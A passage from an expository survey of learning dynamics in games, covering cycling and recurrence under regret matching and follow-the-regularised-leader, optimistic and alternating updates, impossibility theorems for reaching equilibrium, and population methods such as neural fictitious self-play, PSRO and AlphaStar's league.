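Li and Huang's September paper adds a practical use for the arrow's length. Calculating NashConv in poker requires a best response, which takes a lot of computation. They found that the growth of the squared lengths closely tracked NashConv in Kuhn's game and Leduc hold'em, so a program could monitor its progress with 126 times fewer best-response calculations in Kuhn's game and 64 times fewer in Leduc.

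The proofs for poker also require the game to have an equilibrium in which no player's own choices rule out any of that player's information sets. Kuhn's game has one, since the first player can check with every card and the second player acts only once. Hold'em probably doesn't, because good players fold some hands at once and never face the later decisions with them. The speed guarantees also weaken as the equilibrium's probability of reaching the rarest information set gets smaller, and in large games it can be tiny. Leduc hold'em, the larger of the two poker games in these tests, has 288 information sets, compared with $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ in the game that Cepheus plays.

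## Proofs that the current strategy keeps cycling, from 2002

Regret matching's current strategy can keep cycling while its average approaches equilibrium. From 2002, mathematicians and computer scientists showed that many standard learning rules behave this way. If two players adjust continuously in a zero-sum game that requires them to randomise, their current strategies circle the equilibrium forever. The circles usually widen when the players adjust in separate steps, as computer programs do. Small changes to the rules can make the circles shrink, but several theorems limit what any rule can achieve outside two-player zero-sum games. Some researchers therefore argue that the cycle is a better prediction than the equilibrium.

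### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the action shares of a single population follow closed loops under the replicator equation. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002, *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*) gave each of two players a separate replicator equation. The equations track the probabilities of a player's actions instead of population shares, and the payoffs depend on the other player's current mixture. When each adjustment is very small, these equations describe reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has worked.

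They also added a payoff for ties, in which the first player wins $\varepsilon$ points from the second. For example, suppose two television companies compete for the same time slot, and viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the company that makes it better gets more viewers. The game is still zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each option one third of the time.

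The product of all six probabilities, three for each player, stays constant during play. The product of the three shares in a single population is also constant, and because only two of those shares can vary freely, the population must follow a closed loop. Two players have four probabilities that can vary freely, so a constant product still allows paths that never close.

The simulated paths were regular with $\varepsilon = 0$, but some became chaotic with larger values. In a chaotic path, a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially and soon makes the path unpredictable. The table shows roughly how long such a difference takes to double, in the equation's time units. The first player starts with 50% rock, and the second with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors.

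| First player's initial share of paper | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | regular | 14 | 11 |
| 2% | regular | 20 | 20 |
| 3% | regular | 42 | 25 |
| 4% | regular | regular | 57 |
| 5% | regular | regular | regular |

Regular and chaotic paths are so finely interwoven that one can't generally tell in advance which kind a starting point will produce. In both cases, the players' payoffs average out to the equilibrium payoffs over time.

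Sato and colleagues pointed out that an opponent who notices a regular cycle can predict and exploit it, so a regular cycle suggests that the learning rule is too crude to describe a person. They conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, where nobody can predict play well enough to exploit it.

### Following the regularised leader

In fictitious play, a player always chooses the action with the highest total score so far. "Follow the regularised leader" softens this rule with a penalty for lopsided strategies. If $y(a)$ is the total that action $a$ would have earned so far, the player uses the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises

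$$\sum_a x(a)\,y(a) - h(x),$$

where $h$ is the penalty, or regulariser.

With the penalty $h(x) = \sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$, which is lowest for an even mixture, the solution is

$$x(a) = \frac{e^{y(a)}}{\sum_b e^{y(b)}}.$$

If the totals for rock, paper and scissors are 1, 0 and 0, the player chooses rock 58% of the time and paper and scissors 21% each. When the totals change continuously, taking the logarithm of this formula and differentiating gives the replicator equation. When they change in separate rounds, the rule is called multiplicative weights. After each round, the player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the action's payoff and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

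Another common penalty is half the sum of the squared probabilities. With the same totals of 1, 0 and 0, it makes the player choose rock every time. A player using this penalty can drop an action completely and bring it back later, whereas multiplicative weights always gives every action some probability.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that every rule in this family has low regret in continuous time. A player with three actions who uses the first penalty and starts from an even mixture has average regret of at most $\ln 3 / t$, or about $1.1/t$, after time $t$, whatever the opponent does. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but the paper also proves that the current strategies generally don't.

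### Why almost every path returns

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use every action, such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. If both players use follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time, almost every path is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different regularisation penalties.

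First, the motion preserves volume. A player's strategy depends only on the differences between the totals of the player's actions. Those differences change at a rate set only by the opponent's strategy. A cloud of starting points in the space of these differences can therefore stretch and bend, but its volume can't shrink. The cloud can't collapse onto a single point, so the paths in it can't all converge to the equilibrium.

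The second fact is that a certain distance to the equilibrium stays constant. For the first penalty, this distance is

$$D = \sum_a x^*(a)\ln\frac{x^*(a)}{x(a)} + \sum_b y^*(b)\ln\frac{y^*(b)}{y(b)},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now the two players' current strategies and $x^*$ and $y^*$ their equilibrium strategies. $D$ is zero at equilibrium and grows without limit as a probability that should be positive approaches zero. If $u$ is the first player's expected score, $D$ changes at the rate

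$$\frac{dD}{dt} = u(x, y^*) - u(x^*, y).$$

When the equilibrium uses every action, each action must earn the same against it, because otherwise a player would drop the worse ones. Both terms then equal the value of the game, so $D$ never changes. In rock-paper-scissors, this means that the product of the six probabilities is constant, which is the conserved quantity that Sato and colleagues found.

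Because $D$ is constant, the differences between the totals stay within a bounded region. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, that bounded motion that preserves volume must recur. The images of any small region after 1, 2, 3 and more units of time all have the same volume, so infinitely many of them cannot all fit in a bounded space without overlapping. If the images at times 5 and 12 overlap, running the motion backwards by 5 units shows that some points of the original region return to it after 7 units.

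A result about "almost every" path can fail on a set of starting points with zero volume, and self-play can start in such a set, because a learner playing a copy of itself in a symmetric game always holds the same strategy as its opponent. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, covered this case for the replicator equation in a single population playing a symmetric zero-sum game. They proved that the equation's paths are recurrent if and only if some equilibrium uses every strategy. With three strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, the recurrent paths repeat exactly.

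Mertikopoulos and colleagues extended their recurrence theorem to networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours. In *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020), Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues proved recurrence for a class of games whose payoffs change in response to what the players do. The average strategies in those games converge to the equilibrium of the average game.

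Training a neural network changes its parameters directly and its strategy only indirectly. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, modelled this with smooth functions that turn parameters into strategies. Players who adjusted their parameters by following the gradient in continuous time could still cycle, or get stuck where the functions are flat, at points that aren't equilibria of the game.

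### When the equilibrium leaves out some actions

Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that loses a point to each of the other three. The equilibrium never uses it. An opponent playing the equilibrium strategy gains a point each time the fourth action is used, so $D$ is no longer constant but falls at a rate equal to the sum of the two players' probabilities for that action. As these probabilities approach zero, $D$ levels off, and the players keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors.

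Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that this happens in general, under a mild condition on the penalties. The players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses, and then keep cycling among the rest. The current strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are therefore sure to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

### Hidden cards

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the recurrence theorem to games such as poker. Follow-the-regularised-leader runs separately at each information set and adds up counterfactual values, which counterfactual regret minimisation also uses. The distance to equilibrium is a sum over all information sets, each weighted by the probability that the player's own equilibrium choices lead there.

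The theorem has three conditions:

- The game must be "monotone", a class that includes all two-player zero-sum games and networks of them.
- The rewards must depend only on what happens in the game, not on the probabilities with which the players chose their actions.
- Some equilibrium must use every action at every information set.

The one-bet poker game meets these conditions if A always bets a king, which leaves only A's bluffing rate $b$ and B's calling rate $c$, at 1/3 and 2/3 in equilibrium. With the replicator equation at both information sets, a constant distance means that

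$$b\,(1-b)^2\,c^2\,(1-c)$$

never changes. If both players start at one half, A's bluffing rate swings between 14% and 57% forever, and B's calling rate between 43% and 86%. When A is bluffing 57% of the time, a B who always calls holds A to 0.215 chips per hand, well below the third of a chip that A is guaranteed at equilibrium.

The third condition excludes many real games. In Kuhn's three-card game, a second player facing a bet always calls with a king and never with a jack, so no equilibrium uses every action, and the theorem doesn't apply. Perolat and colleagues also showed how to change the rewards to stop the recurrence, and later self-play programs adopted these changes.

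### Finite steps spiral outwards

The recurrence result holds in continuous time. A computer adjusts strategies in steps, which makes the behaviour worse. The simplest example is a game in which the first player chooses a number $x$, the second chooses a number $y$, and the first pays the second $xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Matching pennies has the same payoff, apart from a constant factor, if $x$ and $y$ measure how far each player's probability of showing heads is from one half.

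In simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, each player moves in the direction that improves their own payoff:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel, which gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at every step. In continuous time, the path would be a circle, but each finite step moves along the tangent at the current point and so ends outside the circle. With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance grows by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.70$ over 100 steps, so the distance grows by a factor of 1.64. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. A thousand steps of size 0.01 cover about the same stretch of the cycle as 100 steps of size 0.1, and they increase the distance by 5%.

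Multiplicative weights has the same problem. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors use the same strategy. The payoffs of the three actions add up to zero, so multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta v}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $v$ is the action's payoff, leaves the product of the probabilities unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities then divides this product by $Z^3$, where $Z$ is their sum before rescaling. $Z$ is at least one because $e^{\eta v} \geq 1 + \eta v$ and the player's average payoff is zero. The product therefore falls at every step, except at equilibrium, and the players drift towards the edges. From half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, one step of size 1 lowers the product by 4.6%, and one of size 0.1 lowers it by 0.05%.

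Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved generally that multiplicative weights moves players away from an equilibrium that uses every action and towards the boundary, where some actions' probabilities approach zero. The result also holds when the players use different step sizes, for some decreasing step sizes, and for other follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms.

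Players' strategies still don't settle at an equilibrium when they draw actions at random instead of using expected payoffs. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows this for games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Once the strategies leave any closed region that stays clear of the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite.

These proofs don't contradict the guarantees for average strategies. But a programmer who stops training and keeps the latest strategy may get one that is more exploitable than an earlier one.

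### Steps that turn the spiral inwards

The outward spiral stops if the players take turns. On the payoff $xy$, the first player updates $x$, and the second then responds to the new value. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ now stays constant, so the players move around an ellipse. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, showed that players who alternate this way cycle within a bounded region and have bounded total regret.

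Alternating updates also help the average strategy, though the current strategy still cycles. Nan and Iyengar (2025) proved in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that, with small constant steps, the error of the average shrinks like $1/T$ when an equilibrium uses every action. Their numerical analysis suggests that with simultaneous updates it shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

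Optimistic steps, which double the newest gradient and subtract the previous one, make the current strategy converge:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta\,y_t + \eta\,y_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 2\eta\,x_t - \eta\,x_{t-1}.$$

The combination $2y_t - y_{t-1}$ is what $y$ would be at the next step if it kept changing at the same rate. The player is therefore moving approximately along the gradient at the point where the step will end. An exact version of such a step would divide the squared distance by $1 + \eta^2$ every time, the reverse of what simultaneous steps do. With the extrapolated gradient and small steps, the squared distance soon shrinks by the factor

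$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\eta^2}}{2}$$

per step. For $\eta = 0.1$, that is 0.9899, a loss of about 1% where the simultaneous step gains 1%. The next table gives the distance from equilibrium when the players start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Simultaneous | Taking turns | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 2.70 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
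| 1,000 | 145 | 0.98 | 0.006 |

Researchers took up these methods largely because of generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The two networks often cycle during training. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the current strategies of optimistic players converge for payoffs like $xy$, in any number of dimensions. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that they converge exponentially fast with a suitable fixed step size if the payoff matrix is invertible.

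Those results allow $x$ and $y$ to be any numbers, but probabilities must stay between zero and one. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that an optimistic form of multiplicative weights also converges under this constraint.

In a related method, the extra-gradient step, the players take a trial step, measure the gradient there, go back, and use that gradient for the real step. On the payoff $xy$, this multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, which is about 0.990 for $\eta = 0.1$. It shrinks the distance nearly as fast as the optimistic step but needs two gradients per step instead of one. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved that it also converges in some problems with more complicated payoffs, where the ordinary method can spiral outwards.

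### The cycle as the prediction

Optimistic rules are meant to stop cycling, but some researchers think it is a mistake to expect players to reach equilibrium. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, economists had suggested that the cycle in Shapley's game was a better "solution" than its unstable equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras later proposed defining the meaning of a game as the stable behaviour its players' learning leads to, even if that is a cycle or something more complex.

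A sink equilibrium makes part of this idea precise. In a graph of every combination of fixed actions the players could choose, an arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player could make the change and do at least as well. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. If players keep making such changes at random, they eventually enter a sink equilibrium and never leave.

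Jordan's three-player coin game has eight combinations of heads and tails. Six of them form the cycle that fictitious play approaches, and in each of these exactly one player wants to switch. In the other two, all three players want to switch, and a switch by any one of them leads into the cycle. The six combinations are therefore the game's only sink equilibrium.

In February 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that if a sink equilibrium is a simple cycle like this, it is stable under both the replicator equation and the continuous form of fictitious play, whatever the exact payoffs. Under the replicator equation, the cycle attracts every path that starts close enough. For other cycles, they found an efficient test for stability. Any cycle that is stable under one rule is also stable under the other.

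Players may also be better off on a cycle than at equilibrium. In a family of games based on Jordan's, an earlier team led by Robert Kleinberg found that the payoffs on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher.

Alpha-Rank, which researchers at DeepMind and several universities published in 2019, turns the same idea into a ranking. It models populations that occasionally try a new action and usually keep it if it gives a higher payoff, then ranks the combinations of actions by the share of time the populations spend at each in the long run. When selection is strong, the populations spend nearly all their time in sink equilibria. In Jordan's game, they spend about a sixth of the time at each of the six combinations on the cycle and almost none at the other two. In games with several players, this ranking is much easier to compute than an equilibrium, and it doesn't require choosing between equilibria.

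The approach is not very informative for rock-paper-scissors, however. Players can get from any of the nine combinations of moves to any other through a series of improvements, so the only sink equilibrium contains all nine. Alpha-Rank gives rock, paper and scissors equal shares, as the Nash equilibrium does.

### Why no rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Theorems about the limits of learning rules also support treating cycles as predictions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies "uncoupled" rules, in which players know their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies but not the other players' payoffs. It proves that no smooth, deterministic, continuous-time rule of this kind is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game.

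One of their proofs uses Jordan's game with heads and tails swapped for one player, so that the first player wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Every win is worth one point, and at the only equilibrium each player shows heads half the time. If the third player instead earns 13/12 of a point for winning with heads, the first player shows heads 52% of the time at the new equilibrium, because the third player is indifferent between heads and tails only at that frequency. The other two players still show heads 50% of the time.

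A rule that always reaches equilibrium must keep the players there once they arrive, so in the new game the first player stays at 52%. The first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule can't use the other players' payoffs. In the original game, a first player who has drifted to 52% while the others are at 50% must therefore stay there too. The same argument applies to the other two players, so near the equilibrium no player's own deviation pulls that player back. As in the recurrence theorem, the motion therefore doesn't shrink volumes there, but a rule that drew in all nearby paths would have to.

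*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. It covers every continuous rule in which the players' next strategies depend only on their current ones, even if the players know the whole game. The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. No such rule can make every path flow steadily into the loop, because the motion would then squeeze the whole space of strategies, which has no holes, onto a ring, which has one, and that is topologically impossible. In a related family of games, some starting points never lead even to an approximate equilibrium, for errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

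Neither theorem applies to rules that use randomness and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no one randomises, whenever one exists.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that the exact version of the topological theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence and on an unusual game whose infinitely many equilibria result from numerical coincidences. In two-player games without such coincidences, the simple rule of choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it always works. But the players must already know an equilibrium, and researchers know of no efficient way to find one in general.

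Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable. They think that if a rule reached equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were easy to compute, an efficient method for finding equilibria would also exist, and most computer scientists doubt that one does. The conjecture is unproven, and Biggar and colleagues showed that a common style of proof probably can't settle it.

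None of these theorems applies to games known to be two-player and zero-sum, such as two-player poker. Hart and Mas-Colell explicitly exempt them, because a player who knows that the game is zero-sum also knows the opponent's payoffs. The equilibria of such a game can't form a ring either, since any mixture of two equilibrium strategies is another equilibrium strategy. Optimistic rules do reach equilibrium in these games, so cycling in a poker program is a fault that better methods can correct. The case for predicting a cycle instead of an equilibrium is stronger in other games. In the unstable laboratory games of Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, the cycle predicted people's average choices better than the equilibrium did.

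## Training against a population of past opponents, from 2015

Optimistic steps make a learner's current strategy converge by changing how it adjusts. Another remedy is to keep the same adjustment rule but train the learner against many earlier strategies instead of only the latest one. The hall of fame method did this for evolved players in the 1990s, and from 2015 researchers combined the idea with neural networks and reinforcement learning.

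### Neural fictitious self-play

Fictitious play takes every earlier opponent into account, but in a large game a program cannot calculate an exact best response or the exact average of past play. In 2015, Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver proposed learning both from samples of play. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used a separate neural network for each and called the method neural fictitious self-play.

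The best-response network estimates how much reward each action will bring in the current situation, and a player using it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. This network learns by deep Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards the reward the player received plus the network's estimate for the best next action. The average network gives a probability for each action and learns by imitating the choices the player made while using the best-response network.

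In Leduc hold'em, each player repeats these steps:

1. Before a hand, it picks the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network with probability 0.9, and uses that network for the whole hand.
2. It stores every move and its reward in an experience memory, which holds the latest 200,000 moves.
3. If it is using the best-response network, it also stores its choices in an imitation memory, which has room for two million.
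4. At regular intervals, it trains the best-response network on random samples from the experience memory and the average network on random samples from the imitation memory.

Step 1 uses both networks because players who always used their average strategies would give each other the right opponent to train against but would never produce the best-response moves that the average network has to imitate. If they always used their best responses, they would again be training against the latest opponent. Playing best responses in a tenth of the hands is enough to supply the imitation memory. When Heinrich and Silver raised the share to half, exploitability stopped improving early.

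The imitation memory has to represent all past choices equally. Once it is full, each new choice is stored with a probability that falls as the total number of choices grows, and if stored, it replaces a random old one. After ten million choices, each has the same one-in-five chance of being in the memory. Learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent choices.

Neural fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc hold'em, which fictitious play with exact calculations typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. Heinrich and Silver also ran plain deep Q-learning in self-play with twelve combinations of settings and kept the best result. The Q-learner's current strategy remained highly exploitable, as expected of a player that never randomises. They trained a separate network to imitate its average strategy, and that didn't approach equilibrium either.

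This failure was surprising because averaging is often enough to cancel out a cycle. Heinrich and Silver attribute it to the data. A Q-learner that always follows its latest strategy trains on long runs of similar hands from a narrow part of the game, so its estimates elsewhere are poor. In neural fictitious self-play, the players mostly follow an average of their past strategies, which changes more and more slowly and so gives both networks steadier data.

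Heinrich and Silver also trained the method on limit hold'em without any built-in knowledge of card strength. In matches against the three best programs of the 2014 competition, it always took the average network's most likely action and lost between 13.6 and 52.1 thousandths of a big blind per hand. These results do not measure its exploitability.

### Policy-space response oracles

Instead of squeezing all past strategies into one network, a program can keep them separately and decide how often to use each. Lanctot and colleagues introduced this method as policy-space response oracles. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a strategy, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response. The program starts with one strategy per player and repeats four steps:

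1. Play all the existing strategies against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, which gives a mixture of the existing strategies.
3. Train a new neural network against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new network to the population.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalises the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003 for games that fit in a table. It is also close to the Nash memory that Ficici and Pollack used with evolved players. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) describes how several research communities had worked on parts of the method.

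The table shows how it works in rock-paper-scissors when the population starts with rock alone and the training step finds exact best responses.

| Round | Population | Solution of the results table | Best response | Its score | Exploitability of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | all rock | paper | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | all paper | scissors | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | none better than a tie | 0 | 0 |

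As with the Nash memory, rock stays in the population even when the solution gives it zero probability, so the cycle stops. By round 3, the results table contains the complete game and no reply to its solution scores above zero, so the program adds no more strategies.

Step 2 can use other rules for weighting the strategies. Lanctot and colleagues note that putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and an equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. With equal weights in this example, the best response to rock and paper is paper again. The program adds paper twice more before it adds scissors, because it can shift the weights only by adding copies, whereas solving the table shifts them at once.

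An equilibrium mixture can leave out most of the population, and a network trained only against the remaining strategies may play badly in situations they never reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every strategy a minimum probability. In Leduc hold'em, the setting that reduced NashConv the most reserved 40% of the weight for these minimums, so with ten strategies each would get at least 4%.

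In Leduc hold'em, response oracles lowered exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended lower. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because a response-oracle player mixes by picking one complete strategy before the hand, whereas the average network in neural fictitious self-play can learn accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand. Response oracles won more against weak fixed opponents because they had trained to beat a range of flawed players.

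A varied set of opponents also helps in games with less obvious cycles. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of players in a simple game of laser tag and repeated the training with different random starts. On a small map, pairs that had trained together scored an average of 30.4 points between them, while pairs made up of players from different runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, the loss was 72%. The players had learned to deal with one particular opponent. Training against mixtures of opponents cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

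### The cost of a large population

A population for rock-paper-scissors must include all three strategies because the game's only equilibrium uses all of them. The same is true of the number-matching game that Daskalakis and Pan used to disprove Karlin's conjecture, so its population must include all $n$ numbers. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many longer games use a smaller share of the available strategies. But in a game like poker, even a small share can be many strategies.

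Each addition takes a lot of computation. With $K$ strategies on each side, adding one more to each creates $2K + 1$ new pairings, which is 21 when $K = 10$ and 201 when $K = 100$. Every pairing needs enough matches to average out luck. The table grows much faster with more players, and ten strategies for each of six players would fill a million cells. The program also has to train a new network each round, and that network often has to relearn the basics of the game.

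Lanctot and colleagues reduced the waiting by fixing the number of rounds in advance and training all the networks at once, each against a mixture of the unfinished networks from earlier rounds. This version needs no results table, but its opponents are always slightly out of date. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) stresses that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may still miss a good response, in which case the population looks complete when it isn't.

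Researchers are still trying to make both steps more efficient. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing the matches that fill the results table as the step that takes the most computation, and proposes a version without them. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train the responses with less play.

### Training on strengths

Once no reply beats the population's mixture, the basic method stops, even if stronger versions of the same strategies exist. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a game in which each strategy is a point in a disc. Strategy $v$ scores $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$ against $w$, which is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from $v$ to $w$.

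Three points at equal distances from the centre and 120 degrees apart play rock-paper-scissors with each other. If the disc has radius 1, each win is worth 0.22 when the points lie halfway out and 0.87 when they lie at the edge. An equal mixture of the inner three scores zero against everything, so nothing pushes the program toward the outer three. Yet outer paper wins twice as much as inner paper against an opponent who always plays rock.

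Balduzzi and colleagues therefore changed the training step. In their "rectified" version, each strategy in the mixture trains only against the strategies it beats or ties with. If rock is at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240, rock improves fastest against scissors by moving in the direction of 30 degrees, which takes it outwards. It improves fastest against paper by moving in the direction of 150 degrees, which takes it inwards and makes it more like scissors. If all three trained against the strategies that beat them, they would shrink towards the centre, where everything ties.

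They tested the rule on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each secretly divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Blotto has many cycles. For example, (6, 0, 4) beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (0, 4, 6), which beats (6, 0, 4).

To compare two methods, Balduzzi and colleagues let each population choose its best mixture against the other and recorded the expected result. The rectified version beat the others across a wide range of training budgets. Responding to the equilibrium and responding to an equal mixture did about equally well, and plain self-play came last when only its final strategy counted. When they kept every strategy it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both of the simpler population methods. In Blotto, then, much of the benefit came from keeping old strategies, whatever rule had produced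 them.

The budgets left out the matches played to fill in the results table, which would have counted against the population methods. The test also compared populations only with each other and didn't measure their exploitability. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the rectified rule can fill a population with narrow specialists if each strategy has a trick that works on only a few opponents.

### AlphaStar's league

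In video games, where a single match takes thousands of decisions, many projects save copies of the learner and draw some of its opponents from them. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, report that OpenAI Five, a team of programs for the game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. It played more often against the past versions it still had more to learn from. Hernandez and colleagues also compared several schemes for choosing opponents in a simple game, and under some of them the learner still cycled.

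DeepMind's AlphaStar used a more elaborate scheme for StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that plain self-play may chase cycles in this game indefinitely. Their agents first learned to imitate recorded human games, and then trained against one another in a "league" of current agents and saved copies. The league had three kinds of agent:

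- Main agents try to beat everyone. There was one for each of StarCraft's three races, the factions a player can choose.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them. There were three of these.
- League exploiters play against all the saved players and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. There were six of these.

A main agent played 35% of its matches against itself and half against saved players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to old main agents it could no longer beat and to past main exploiters. It met each saved player in proportion to how often that player beat it, a method Vinyals and colleagues call prioritised fictitious self-play. If three saved players beat the agent in 80%, 15% and 5% of games, they would supply 80%, 15% and 5% of these matches, whereas ordinary fictitious play would give each a third.

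The exploiters exist because an agent trained to beat everyone gains little from perfecting a risky trick that works against only one opponent. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone. DeepMind periodically reset both kinds of exploiter to the version that had only imitated humans, so that they would find new tricks. An exploiter's strategy could be easy to beat, because it only had to make the main agents fix a weakness.

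Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments, with one map, one race and shorter training, to measure how the choice of opponents affected performance. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test players and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Win rate against the most difficult past version |
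|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, equally often | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half itself, half prioritised past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Judging by win rates, the agent trained by plain self-play typically lost to at least one of its own earlier versions. An Elo ranking would have hidden this, because the agent's rating was almost the same as that of the best mixture. Training only on past versions largely prevented these losses but made learning much slower. The half-and-half mixture learned as fast as plain self-play and kept most of the ability to beat past versions.

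Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1540 to 1693. Adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824, which is 305 points above plain self-play. On the scale used in chess, a 305-point lead means winning about 85% of games.

The full league trained for 44 days, using 32 of Google's specialised AI chips per agent, and created almost 900 players. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players with all three races. There was also some evidence that the league had avoided cycling. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of all the players so far, and it gave most of the weight to recent ones. If the league had been cycling, old players would have kept returning to the mixture.

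This evidence covers only opponents that the league produced. In the ranked games, the human opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the games didn't measure how well someone could learn to exploit it through repeated play.

*Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games*, a later study of 888 players from the final league, found that the specialised exploiters formed their own group. The main agents were generally stronger than the league exploiters, as intended.

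Smaller groups found the league hard to reproduce. In the *TStarBot-X* (2020) project, training the exploiters for as many steps as in AlphaStar took more than ten days between resets. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as training went on. Exploiters that can't win don't expose the main agent's weaknesses, so a league needs enough computing power to train the exploiters as well as the main agent.

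### Language models that play themselves

Since 2025, several projects have trained language models on competitive games, mainly to improve general reasoning, using the games as a source of practice problems that need no human answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, with an instruction specifying its role. This is plain self-play, since the opponent is always the current model and not a saved version.

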